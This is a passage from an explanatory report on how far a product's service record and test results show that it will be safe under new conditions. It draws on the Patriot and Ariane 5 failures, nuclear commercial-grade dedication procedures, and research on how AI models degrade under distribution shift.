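| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the Scud would be outside the range gate and the battery would not track it.

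Skeel pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that the rounding error should still have been harmless. To predict a missile's position, the computer needs only the time between two radar pulses. If both readings are 0.3433 seconds too low, the error almost vanishes when the computer subtracts one from the other. But when programmers modified the software for fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate way of converting the clock time. They did not insert it in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it, so the computer subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one. After 100 hours, it would have calculated an interval of about 1.34 seconds for two pulses one second apart. If Skeel is right, adapting the Patriot to Scuds created the fault, which became fatal because the system had been running for so long.

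On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Patriot officials knew that the system would lose a Scud once the shift reached 50%, and the shift grew in proportion to running time, so they could have worked out the 20-hour limit by simple multiplication. They did not, because they assumed that nobody else ran a battery for eight hours or more at a stretch. They released corrected software on 16 February, and five days later warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

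### What a service record is evidence for

A proven-in-use argument cites a product's past service to justify a new use, and some industries, including nuclear power, accept performance records as formal evidence. According to Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, the past conditions must be similar to the new ones, the product must stay the same, and someone must have recorded every failure and all the time in use. A version with a bug fixed usually counts as a different product. The Patriot in the Gulf met none of these requirements. The targets and running times were new, and the Army changed the software six times during the conflict. US commanders decided not to use data recorders because they feared that the recorders would shut the system down.

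The lack of records also made it hard to tell how well the Patriot worked overall. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed target for only about 9% of engagements. The Patriot's project manager had claimed success against 70% of the Scuds, but GAO found that his main documents did not support that figure.

Ariane 4 had succeeded in 113 of 116 launches by 2003. Assuming an hour per mission, Schäbe and Braband estimated that its inertial system had been used for about 116 hours. Claiming SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, would require about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure. But even 300,000 hours on Ariane 4 would not have revealed the fault, because the number that overflowed on Ariane 5 could never get large enough on Ariane 4's trajectory.

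Conditions can also change without anyone deciding to change them. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s. One fault appeared only when an operator typed a certain sequence of keys within eight seconds, which took some practice. As operators became faster, they began using the machine outside the conditions in which it had worked safely.

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike had released it partly because earlier updates of the same kind had worked, according to the company's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report*. But the tests and the earlier updates had all accepted any value for the 21st item of input, so the software had never needed to read that item. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains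 that the July update was the first to require it. The earlier successful releases had therefore provided no evidence about the part that failed.

Old evidence can still be useful after a change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes a statistical method for a driverless car that has operated in a city in one season and will now operate there in another. The method combines the old record with new driving data, so the car needs less new testing. It relies on the assessor's belief that the new conditions are at least as safe as the old ones. That belief may be reasonable when a car goes from winter to summer, but the Ariane engineers could have wrongly believed the same about their new rocket.

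A hospital can ask similar questions about an AI system's record. Suppose a supplier says its X-ray software has read two million images in other hospitals. The hospital should ask whether those images came from patients and machines like its own, whether the software has changed since, and how anyone would have noticed a mistake. If no radiologist checked the images that the software called normal, the total shows how widely the software has been used but not how often it was right.

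The people who change the conditions may not know which assumption they are breaking. At Dhahran, the crew could have known how long their Patriot battery had been running, but nobody had told them the limit, and the officials who had the data to calculate it did not know how long crews were running their batteries. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive, and check each one against the restrictions on the equipment's use.

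### Why an identical backup did not help

A backup protects well against random faults, such as a broken wire. If each of two units fails on one flight in a thousand, independently of the other, both fail on about one in a million. But if a design fault stops one unit whenever the rocket goes too fast, it stops an identical unit too. According to the Board, the Ariane programme had a culture of planning only for random hardware failures. Its engineers therefore designed each unit to shut down after a software error, on the assumption that its hardware had broken. On this flight, that shut down two units whose hardware was working.

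Copies of an AI model share their faults too. Models from different companies also share mistakes, so a buyer who uses one to check another may miss some of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer both got about 22% of the questions in one test set wrong, and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. The two models had no publicly stated connection. The study also found that more accurate models tended to share more of their errors.

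*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar results for 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Weaker models in the vote may explain part of that gap. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a buyer would not know which one. These are tests of language models on written questions, and a camera paired with a radar might share fewer errors. The buyer would have to measure how often both are wrong on the same case in the new conditions.

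### Finding and fixing the fault

Investigators could find the faults in Ariane and the Patriot because people had written the software line by line. The Ariane investigators recovered both inertial units, read their memory and matched it to the code. The Board's first recommendation was to switch off the alignment function after lift-off. The Army released corrected Patriot software five days after receiving the Israeli data, and GAO checked the correction by doing the key calculations itself.

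A trained neural network's answers depend on millions or billions of numbers set during training. Engineers can seldom trace a mistake to a few of those numbers, and there is rarely a single wrong line of code to find. The network also usually has no known limit, like 32,767, that would let an engineer calculate in advance where it will fail. Given an unfamiliar input, it usually returns an answer that looks like any other instead of stopping, so its users may not notice that anything is wrong.

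Developers usually try to correct a network by training it further on examples like those it got wrong. This can change many of its weights and may introduce errors in cases it used to get right. By Schäbe and Braband's rule, the retrained model is a different product, and its service record starts again from zero. The buyer cannot check the correction by calculation, as GAO did, and has to repeat the tests the old version passed as well as the one it failed.

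## How nuclear plants accept commercial equipment for safety functions

Before an American nuclear plant can use an ordinary commercial part in a safety system, it must carry out commercial-grade dedication, the nuclear industry's procedure for accepting a commercial item for a safety function. A good record elsewhere is not enough by itself. The procedure would suit a buyer of AI because it covers software and has a rule for properties that the buyer cannot check.

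The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, expects makers of safety equipment to follow a strict quality assurance programme under a regulation called Appendix B. As utilities built fewer reactors, some suppliers dropped these programmes, according to the Nuclear Construction Issues Group's *Guideline for the Utilization of Commercial Grade Items*. Existing plants still needed spare parts, so they bought commercial ones. Once a plant has accepted a commercial item for a safety function, a process called dedication, the NRC treats the item as equivalent to one made under Appendix B.

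### From safety function to critical characteristics

The NRC's *Commercial Grade Dedication* (2023), a procedure for the agency's inspectors, sets out the steps. Engineers working for the plant or for a specialist company write down the item's safety function and the conditions in which it must work, including accidents and earthquakes. They review the maker's data and other plants' experience with the item, and list the ways it could fail in this use. They use that list to identify the critical characteristics, the properties the item needs to perform its safety function. They then set a pass mark for each characteristic and choose how to verify it.

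Suppose a plant wants to use a commercial relay, an electrically operated switch, to start a cooling pump in an accident. The relay might close too slowly, or an earthquake might shake its contacts apart. Its critical characteristics would therefore include its closing time and the stiffness of the spring that holds the contacts together, but not the colour of its case. The same relay might have different critical characteristics in another circuit.

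If the engineers cannot verify one of the critical characteristics, the plant cannot dedicate the item.

These checks show only that the plant received what it specified. EPRI's *Plant Engineering* (2013), a guideline from the electricity industry's research institute, tells plants to establish that the specification is right before the checks begin. Ariane 5's inertial units would probably have passed such checks, because their specification left out the new trajectory.

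### The four acceptance methods

The most direct method is to test and inspect the item after delivery. The plant may test only a sample if it can justify doing so, for instance because all the parts came from one well-controlled batch. According to the NRC, a matching part number and a certificate do not by themselves show that a part is good enough.

The plant can also survey the manufacturer. Its surveyors visit the factory, read the procedures that control the critical characteristics, and watch the staff follow them. For the relay, they would look at how the factory checks its springs. If they are satisfied, the plant's purchase order requires the manufacturer to keep using those procedures, and the plant repeats the survey periodically. The survey also has to cover any of the manufacturer's suppliers whose work affects the critical characteristics.

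In source verification, the plant's inspector goes to the factory and watches the maker build or test the items. This suits properties that nobody can check in the finished product, such as the quality of a weld inside a sealed case. The inspector can set hold points, where work stops until the inspector has seen it.

The last method uses the past performance of the supplier and the item. NRC inspectors consider a replacement "like-for-like" only if its design, materials and manufacture have not changed. Meeting the same industry standard as the old item is not enough. If the new item is identical, the plant can reuse the old item's list of critical characteristics but should still verify them. If it differs, engineers must work out whether the difference could affect the safety function.

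### Why testing alone cannot show that software is dependable

EPRI published a guideline on digital equipment in 1996, and the NRC accepted it the following year. The guideline divides critical characteristics into three groups, which NRC's *Dedication of Commercial-Grade Digital Instrumentation and Control Items* (2022) summarises. Physical characteristics include size and power supply. Performance characteristics include accuracy and response time. Dependability characteristics include freedom from design errors and how a device handles its own faults. These qualities depend heavily on how carefully the maker developed the product and are hard to verify by testing or inspection alone.

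A relay that closes quickly at 10°C and at 40°C will almost certainly do so at 25°C. Software tests don't support the same inference, because software can be right for one number and wrong for the next. There are also far too many possible inputs to test them all. A controller that reads ten sensors, each with 4,096 possible levels, could receive about 10³⁶ combinations at any moment. Its output may also depend on earlier events, as the Patriot's did on how long it had been running.

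The EPRI guideline therefore calls for a critical digital review. Specialists examine how the maker developed the software, how the device has performed in service, and which protections its designers built in, such as a timer that detects when the program has stopped responding. The guideline also says it is particularly important to identify requirements for functions that the plant will not use or must prohibit. A function that is no longer needed can still cause a failure, as Ariane 5's alignment function did after lift-off. The review depends on judgement, and the NRC acknowledges that different reviewers may reach different results.

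Some people in the industry doubted that a plant could dedicate software, because the NRC's definition of a commercial-grade item has since 1995 excluded products that must be inspected during manufacture because buyers can't verify the finished product. NRC staff decided in 1997 that software could still qualify. They treated the developer's checks during development as a critical characteristic, which a buyer could verify later through audits, examinations and tests. EPRI adds that these checks may not be enough on their own, because the developer's documents may not mention the plant's safety function or analyse how the program could fail in that use.

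The 1997 argument relies on the assumption that careful development produces dependable software. That assumption is plausible when programmers can trace each requirement through the design to particular lines of code, but it is weaker for a neural network, whose developers can follow every procedure and still not know how it will respond to an unfamiliar image.

### Certificates from independent bodies

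Plants have had trouble surveying the makers of digital equipment. The surveys are inconsistent and depend on how much the maker cooperates, according to the American Nuclear Society (2025). Many makers do not think the nuclear market is large enough to justify the effort.

Other industries avoid this problem by buying equipment that an independent body has certified to a safety integrity level (SIL) under the standard IEC 61508. The certifier examines the product's design, the maker's quality controls, the built-in fault detection and the failures recorded in service. The product's safety manual states the conditions the user must maintain for the predicted failure rate to apply. In 2021, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, proposed in NEI 17-06 that plants use these certificates as evidence of dependability.

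The NRC endorsed the proposal in Regulatory Guide 1.250. A plant no longer has to survey the maker's development process itself, but it does have to check the certifier, by observing either a certification or the audit through which a national body accredits the certifier. It also still has to verify the physical and performance characteristics. The version of the guide that NRC staff gave to the agency's safety advisers in September 2022 attached several clarifications:

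- The certifier must have accreditation under an international recognition agreement, because some bodies offer SIL certificates without it.
- Plants may share the work of checking a certifier, but each remains responsible for whether the check was adequate.
- Someone must observe the certification process every three years.
- The buyer should confirm each certificate with the body that issued it, in case it is counterfeit or out of date.
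- The endorsement covers only the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. A buyer relying on a later edition must verify that its requirements for dependability have not changed.

NRC staff gave two reasons for trusting the certificates. Nuclear industry studies indicated that certified devices rarely fail when needed and have few design flaws, and the staff observed the accreditation of one certifier, exida, in 2021. The industry stood to gain from its studies' findings, so the staff's own observation is useful support, although it covered only one company.

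### Testing a closed AI model through its interface

In 2021, before the current generation of commercial models, Al Rashdan, Shaffer and colleagues studied how a plant might use image-recognition software to read gauges and detect fires (*Considerations regarding the Use of Computer Vision Machine Learning*). They assumed the worst case, in which the software replaces a system important to safety. The plant would then have to dedicate every component from outside suppliers, including the cameras, computers and model.

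Suppose a plant wants to replace an employee on fire watch with a closed commercial model that the plant can reach only over the internet. The model's safety function is to raise an alarm within a minute of smoke or flame becoming visible. It might miss a fire in poor light, lose its connection, or mistake a frozen picture for an empty room. The critical characteristics would include the share of fires it detects in each kind of lighting, its response time, how it handles an unusable picture, which model is answering, and dependability.

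The plant could test several of these through the interface. It could stage small fires, send the pictures to the model, and record the answers and how long they took. It could cover the lens, freeze the video and cut the connection to see whether an alarm sounds. Al Rashdan and colleagues recommend testing such systems under low light, vibration, humidity and water spray. They also advise particular attention to missed fires, because these are more dangerous than false alarms.

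According to Al Rashdan and colleagues, NRC-endorsed standards require at least 99% reliability from systems that shut down a reactor. If the plant held its fire watch to the same figure, it would have to stage about 300 independent test fires, with none missed, to be 95% confident that the watch met it. The result would apply only to fires like the staged ones.

The plant should use new pictures of its own rooms, since the model may have trained on public ones. It also could not rely on the model name returned with each answer to show that the developer has not replaced the model. That name is like a part number, which the NRC does not accept as sufficient evidence.

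### What a survey of the developer would have to see

A survey could fill some of these gaps if the developer allowed it. The surveyors would need to see where the training pictures came from, who labelled them, and how many showed industrial rooms in poor light. They would also check how the developer keeps test pictures out of the training data, how it decides that a new version is ready, and what it does when a customer reports a missed fire. The survey would also have to cover the company that hosts the model and any firm that labelled the pictures, because they would count as the developer's suppliers.

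A general quality certificate would not be enough, because an NRC survey must cover the characteristics that matter for this use. The developer would also have little reason to cooperate. If makers of industrial controllers won't open their records for the nuclear market, a company that sells one model to millions of customers is unlikely to open its own for a single fire watch.

An independent certifier might be able to see what the developer hides from individual customers, but would need a standard that connects the training process to the model's behaviour. The NRC has reviewed only the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which predates the models that buyers now want. Even a complete survey would leave some doubt. Training involves chance, as Al Rashdan and colleagues point out, so two models trained by the same method can give different answers to the same picture.

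### Verification at the source and a fixed version

Source verification would suit anything the plant can't check after training. For example, an inspector could visit the developer before training starts, lock away a set of test pictures, and return to watch the developer test the finished model on them. The inspector could also bring pictures from the plant that the developer had never seen.

The inspection is worth doing only if the plant uses the model that the inspector saw. The inspector would record a fingerprint of the model file, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anyone alters the file. If the plant ran the model on its own computers, it could calculate the fingerprint again and compare the two. If the model ran on the developer's computers, the plant would have to trust the developer or send an inspector back.

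A fixed version would have to include the model file, the instructions that go to the model with each picture, the program that resizes the pictures, the filters on the answers and the precision of the arithmetic, because the answers can change if the developer alters any of these. Al Rashdan and colleagues recommend that developers record the first version of any public model or dataset they use and control every later change. They found this especially hard when a public model changes regularly.

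### What a record is worth after an update

Suppose the model has monitored the plant's rooms for two years without trouble. This is good evidence that it rarely raises false alarms, because the plant would have noticed them, but it is very little evidence that the model would detect a fire, since there may not have been any in that time.

An updated model would fail the NRC's like-for-like test because its design has changed. Its earlier service record would also no longer count under Schäbe and Braband's rule. Engineers would have to assess the change, but with a closed model, the release notes might be their only source of information about it.

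A developer that has always announced changes in advance and kept old versions available is a safer choice than one that has not. But a buyer cannot tell from that record whether the new model detects fires.

Under the NRC's rule on critical characteristics that cannot be verified, a plant could not dedicate this model today, because it could not verify the model's dependability or even which version was running. Al Rashdan and colleagues describe a possible way around part of this problem. A buyer who cannot show that the developer worked to nuclear standards can compensate with extensive operating experience and, if necessary, further analysis, tests or inspections. But the version would have to stay fixed long enough to build up that experience. A plant could also leave the safety function to the employee or an ordinary smoke detector and use the model as an additional check.

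### What nuclear regulators have concluded about AI

In September 2024, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which sets out principles and discusses how far existing safety engineering applies to AI. As quoted by MeriTalk, they called AI's rapid pace "somewhat antithetical" to the industry's slow and methodical way of making changes.

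A month later, the NRC published a Southwest Research Institute review of the NRC's rules. The reviewers examined more than 500 regulatory guides and found potential gaps in 71 of them, which they sorted into eight groups. The table is based on the account in Nuclear Engineering International.

| Subject of the guides | Potential gap |
|---|---|
| Manual actions | The guides assume that a person does tasks that AI could do |
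| Special computations | They offer too little help in judging calculations made with AI |
| Tests before operation | AI in safety systems may need extra tests, including tests of malfunctions and fail-safe design |
| Control-room conditions | The guides protect the people in the room, but an autonomous plant might need to protect only equipment |
| Periodic tests and monitoring | They assume that people do these checks; this group has the most guides |
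| Safety software | They are adequate for AI, but may need additions |
| Radiation safety | They reserve certain tasks for certified professionals |
| Training and human factors | It is unclear what operators should learn, or whether AI should be able to hand control back to them |

The NRC nevertheless describes its framework as "generally sufficient" for AI. (Its website now calls AI "super intelligence" because an executive order changed the government's term.) The two findings are compatible, because most of the regulations require an action to be completed without specifying that a person must do it. Exceptions include the rules on modelling a reactor's emergency cooling, which call for models based on physics.

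Rules that permit AI do not specify how an engineer can show that it is safe. The Southwest Research Institute said that a fail-safe design must detect inputs that differ greatly from the development data, identify abnormal outputs, and stop errors from spreading. It also found that existing AI standards cover subjects such as ethics and transparency but are hard to turn into practical guidance.

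The NRC has not yet filled this gap. Matt Dennis, a data scientist at the agency, said in February 2025 that its regulations were "fairly flexible enough to adapt", according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). That September, Dennis reported in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (2025) that an NRC working group preferred writing new guidance for particular uses to making new regulations, leaving things as they were, or relying on standards from professional bodies. He acknowledged that without guidance, applicants and reviewers found it difficult to judge whether an application was complete.

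Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria* found that nuclear plants were concentrating on uses of AI unrelated to safety. Southern Nuclear, for example, uses AI agents to help plan maintenance, according to the American Nuclear Society.

### The costs of dedication and the case for it

The American Nuclear Society describes most attempts to dedicate digital equipment as first-of-a-kind efforts, in which the plant cannot predict how long the work will take, what it will cost or whether it will succeed. Al Rashdan and colleagues report a nuclear industry rule of thumb that checking software properly takes as much work as designing it. No single buyer could afford that much work for a large commercial model. Inspectors from the regulator, the NRC, also spend about 210 hours at each site every four years, examining at least nine items.

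In July 2026, the NRC proposed reducing the burden with a voluntary alternative to Appendix B that would match quality requirements more closely to each item's importance for safety. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would also end the agency's oversight of some suppliers. The public had until 31 August to comment, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The NRC is also losing staff, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*. Dedicating software takes a lot of judgement, so having fewer experienced reviewers could make it riskier to relax the requirements.

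A strict rule can also keep out a product that would improve safety. The employee on fire watch may get tired or look away, so a plant that rejects the model because it cannot verify how the model was trained might be keeping the less reliable of the two. The plant can find out which is more reliable by running the model alongside the employee and comparing what each misses.

The best argument for dedication is that it makes buyers deal with missing evidence before they use the product. A hospital that cannot learn how a model was trained, or whether it has changed, can note the problem and buy the model anyway. Under the nuclear rule, the hospital would have to obtain the evidence, find another product, or use the model only for a task where the missing evidence did not matter.

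Like nuclear plants, several hospitals could also share the cost of one survey of a developer, or rely on one certifier, instead of each asking for access and being refused. Each hospital would still have to check that the survey covered its own use of the model, as the NRC expects of plants that rely on someone else's survey.

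## Stress tests that show how performance falls outside the tested range

A buyer who cannot see how a developer made its model can still give the model harder and harder inputs and count the mistakes. This is a stress test, which deliberately uses conditions that are harder than normal or different from normal. Unlike the results of a chip maker's heat test, the results cannot be converted into a failure rate for ordinary use. But they can show how fast a system gets worse as conditions move away from those its maker tested, and which of several products gets worse most slowly.

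### Lohn's experiment with damaged pictures

In 2020, Lohn ran a simple stress test on image networks that are now old. He took 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet, a large collection used to test whether software can name the object in a picture. He damaged them in ten ways: three kinds of blur, three kinds of noise, darkening, brightening, one large patch over part of the picture, and many small patches covering about the same area. He applied each kind of damage at ten strengths, from slight to severe. Without retraining five well-known networks, he then tested them on the pictures.

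Even on clean pictures, the networks Lohn tested made far more mistakes than safety standards usually allow. On damaged pictures, they mostly got worse gradually. As he increased one kind of blur, for instance, accuracy fell steadily and then levelled off well above chance. He therefore doubted both parts of the common claim that AI is brittle, meaning that it works very well within certain limits and breaks down just outside them.

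No network was best at everything. Two coped well with changes in brightness and two others with noise. All five did worse with many small patches than with one large patch that hid the same share of the picture. Testing the software with tape over part of the camera lens would therefore overestimate how well it performs in falling snow.

How gradual the decline looks depends partly on the range the tester chooses. Lohn used a narrower range for two kinds of noise because they reduce the networks' accuracy more than people's. Average accuracy can also fall smoothly even though individual answers change abruptly, for example if the network suddenly starts getting each of 1,000 pictures wrong at a different point.

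Lohn also looked at published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition system from the Chinese company Baidu. The table shows the percentage of words that the system and human listeners got wrong.

| Recordings | Deep Speech 2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper text, read clearly | 3.10 | 5.03 |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.94 | 4.85 |
| European accents | 18.44 | 12.76 |
| Indian accents | 22.89 | 22.15 |
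| Real background noise | 21.59 | 11.84 |
| Simulated background noise | 42.55 | 31.33 |

Lohn considered the system's decline comparable to people's, but between clear reading and real background noise, the system's error rate rose sevenfold, while people's rose about 2.4 times. A buyer who saw only the first row would have concluded that the software was better than a human typist. Lohn also pointed out that the system may have been trained on similar accents and noise, so some of these recordings may not have been new to it.

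Later work has softened his first finding and complicated the second. Some models now make fewer than one mistake in a hundred on particular tests. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 correctly predicted the result of 99.12% of short computer programs. That error rate is still far too high for a safety function that has to give an answer many times an hour. As for the second finding, accuracy often does fall gradually on average, but researchers have since found cases where two networks are equally accurate in the old hospitals, yet in a new one the first does well and the second does no better than guessing.

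### Failure targets for unfamiliar conditions

Lohn doubted that detecting unfamiliar inputs would be enough for systems that cannot safely stop, so he suggested also setting failure targets for unfamiliar conditions. A certifier would sort conditions into his rough grades of unfamiliarity, set an acceptable error rate for each, and estimate how often each will occur. The table uses invented figures to apply this idea to software that detects small boats in harbour camera footage.

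| Band | Conditions | Errors allowed | Share of time, sheltered port | Share of time, stormy port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Clear daylight | 1% | 90% | 50% |
| Near-distribution | Light rain | 2% | 8% | 30% |
| Somewhat OOD | Heavy rain | 5% | 1.5% | 12% |
| Far OOD | Thick fog | 20% | 0.4% | 6% |
| Very far OOD | Ice on the lens | 50% | 0.1% | 2% |

Software that just met these targets would err about 1.3% of the time at the sheltered port and 3.9% at the stormy one. At the stormy port, fog and ice would account for 8% of the time but more than half of the errors, so most of the testing should take place in fog and ice.

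A buyer who has not seen the training data can put each condition in a provisional band, measure the errors, and move the condition to another band if the result is much worse than expected.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021) advised US military testers to plot their results as a robustness curve, which shows the error rate against the amount of change. The buyer marks the highest error rate it can accept and reads off how much change each product can take before its error rate reaches that limit. Suppose one boat detector misses 1% of boats in clear air and 30% in moderate fog, while another misses 2% and 6%. A foggy port should buy the second, although the first would score better on the usual test.

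Testers can alter either the sensor data or the scene itself. Adding hiss to a recording is easy, but it does not reproduce the way people raise their voices in a noisy room. MIT Lincoln Laboratory therefore recommends changing the real scene where possible. It also recommends searching for the small change that harms performance most, even if no enemy is likely to exploit it. Finally, it recommends keeping the test data from the developer, who could otherwise tune the model to pass.

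### What accuracy in normal conditions predicts

A buyer comparing products can often expect the one with the best ordinary score to also be the best in new conditions, according to Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models and tested them both on data like their training data and on data from another source. When they plotted one score against the other, the points lay almost exactly on a line for many pairs of datasets.

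Image classifiers usually scored lower on new data than on their original test data, but by a predictable amount. When each model's two scores were plotted against each other, the points fell close to a line. R², which is 1 when the points lie exactly on the line, was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models tested on new photographs that other researchers had collected by nearly the same procedure as ImageNet's. It was 0.984 for 162 models that classified satellite images, even though the training images came from 2002 to 2013 and the new ones from 2016 to 2018.

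The points form a straight line only after a change of scale. Let z(accuracy) be the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve to its left, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28. Miller and colleagues showed that in a simple mathematical model of a shift,

z(new accuracy) ≈ (α / γ) × z(ordinary accuracy),

where α is the fraction of the useful signal that survives the shift and γ is the factor by which the noise grows. In one illustration they set α to 0.7 and γ to 1. With those values, the formula gives the following results.

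| Ordinary error rate | Error rate after the shift | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.5% | almost 2 times |
| 1% | 5.2% | 5 times |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 15 times |
| 1 in a million | 440 in a million | 440 times |

The most accurate system is still the most accurate after the shift, but its error rate grows by the largest factor. If real shifts behave like this one, a maker's evidence of a very low error rate becomes much less useful when conditions change. The formula comes from a very simple model, and nobody has checked it at an error rate of one in a million.

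The trend has exceptions. Miller and colleagues tested networks that look for breast cancer in tissue samples, which hospitals stain and photograph in different ways. Among networks that were 95% accurate on samples from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. The trend was also weak when the researchers added random noise to small photographs, with an R² of only 0.44. When they gave the noise the same statistical pattern as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93. Ordinary accuracy can therefore predict performance better under one kind of noise than another, even when the two might look much alike to a buyer.

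A strong overall trend may also hide a group of patients for whom the trend is reversed. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. Across all 71,433 X-rays in the fifth collection, the models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on X-rays from the original four. The researchers then searched for X-rays that reversed this relation and found 55,000 for which the correlation was -0.60. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs or an enlarged central chest.

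A search for a reversed trend could find one by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the X-rays using one set of models and checked the result on others. Random selections kept the positive trend. In a collection of drawings and photographs, the search could reverse the trend only for a small share of the pictures. The reversal in the X-rays therefore probably reflects shortcuts that many of the models had learned, which worked in the first four collections but failed in the fifth.

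Mistakes in the training data can also reverse the trend. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that when researchers mislabeled enough training pictures, the models that scored best in familiar conditions scored worst in new ones. The reversal disappeared when they stopped training before the models had memorized the wrong labels. Hospital records contain wrong diagnoses, so a medical developer could run into the same problem.

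The choice of benchmark may also make the trend look more dependable than it is. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that most popular benchmarks leave out the kinds of shift that would expose shortcuts. It recommends data from before and after a real disruption, such as a pandemic. A buyer can reasonably use ordinary accuracy to draw up a shortlist, but should then test each product in the new conditions and report results separately for each important group.

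### Models with equal scores can fail differently

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) measured how much chance matters in training a network. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, one of the networks Lohn used, on the same pictures, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices in training.

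The copies performed almost equally on ordinary ImageNet pictures, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated pictures, average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, 24 times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. The training data and the ordinary test do not contain enough information to distinguish a network that has learned the right features from one that has learned a shortcut, so the developer gets one or the other by luck. This differs from a case where the training data favor the wrong feature. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer network that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious moles. Retraining it with another random seed would not help, because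 the ink does predict cancer in the training pictures.

Their medical experiments had the same outcome. They trained ten copies of a network that looks for diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera not in the training data. The copies differed more on the new camera than on the standard test. Two copies were nearly the same in how well their confidence matched their accuracy on all four familiar cameras, but they differed clearly on the fifth. The new-camera test had only 287 images, but the researchers calculated that chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference. They found weaker evidence of a similar effect across skin types in a network that classifies skin conditions.

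This result is compatible with the trend that Miller and colleagues found, because the two groups compared different sets of models. Miller and colleagues compared weak models with strong ones, and across such a wide spread of models, ordinary accuracy predicts much of the difference in performance outside the tested range. D'Amour and colleagues compared models with the same ordinary accuracy, so ordinary accuracy could not explain the differences they found. Buyers usually face the second comparison, because the products on a shortlist tend to have similar scores.

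D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test that can reveal such differences. A hospital buying X-ray software could use all of them:

- It could sort ordinary test images into groups, such as images from each of its machines, and compare the error rates.
- It could collect images under new conditions, for example from a portable machine.
- It could make pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as the hospital's printed label in the corner, and check that the answer stays the same.

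The hospital would have to repeat these tests whenever the developer retrained the model, even if the ordinary score stayed the same.

### Why new data without answers are not enough

Stress tests on a hospital's own images are expensive mainly because someone has to establish the correct diagnosis for each one. A hospital has plenty of X-rays from its new machine but few expert diagnoses to go with them. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that estimating the software's accuracy from the images alone always requires an assumption about how the conditions have changed.

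Suppose X-rays are either cloudy or clear, and the software calls every cloudy one diseased. At the old hospital, 500 of 1,000 patients are ill. Of these, 450 have cloudy X-rays, as do 150 of the healthy patients. The software therefore misses 50 ill patients and wrongly flags 150 healthy ones, an error rate of 20%. At the new hospital, 780 of 1,000 X-rays are cloudy. The hospital does not know who is ill, and at least three explanations fit:

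- More patients are ill. If 800 are, and the disease looks the same as before, 720 ill and 60 healthy patients have cloudy X-rays. The software makes 140 mistakes, or 14%.
- More patients have cloudy X-rays, but a cloudy X-ray means what it did before. A quarter of the 780 cloudy ones belong to healthy patients, and an eighth of the 220 clear ones to ill patients. The error rate is about 22%.
- The new machine makes some healthy lungs look cloudy. If 500 patients are still ill and 450 of them have cloudy X-rays, then 330 healthy patients do too. The software makes 380 mistakes, or 38%.

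The first explanation is a label shift, the second a covariate shift and the third a concept shift. No calculation on the unlabelled X-rays can distinguish between them. To tell which explanation is right, someone has to diagnose some of the patients in another way or learn what changed at the hospital.

Garg and colleagues still developed a useful method that uses the model's confidence in each answer. If the model is right on 90% of ordinary test images, the tester finds the confidence level that 90% of its answers exceed. If only 80% of answers exceed that level in the new conditions, the tester estimates an accuracy of 80%. On a range of image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. But the method depends on confidence falling along with accuracy. Under the third explanation above, the software might be just as confident about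 healthy lungs that look cloudy.

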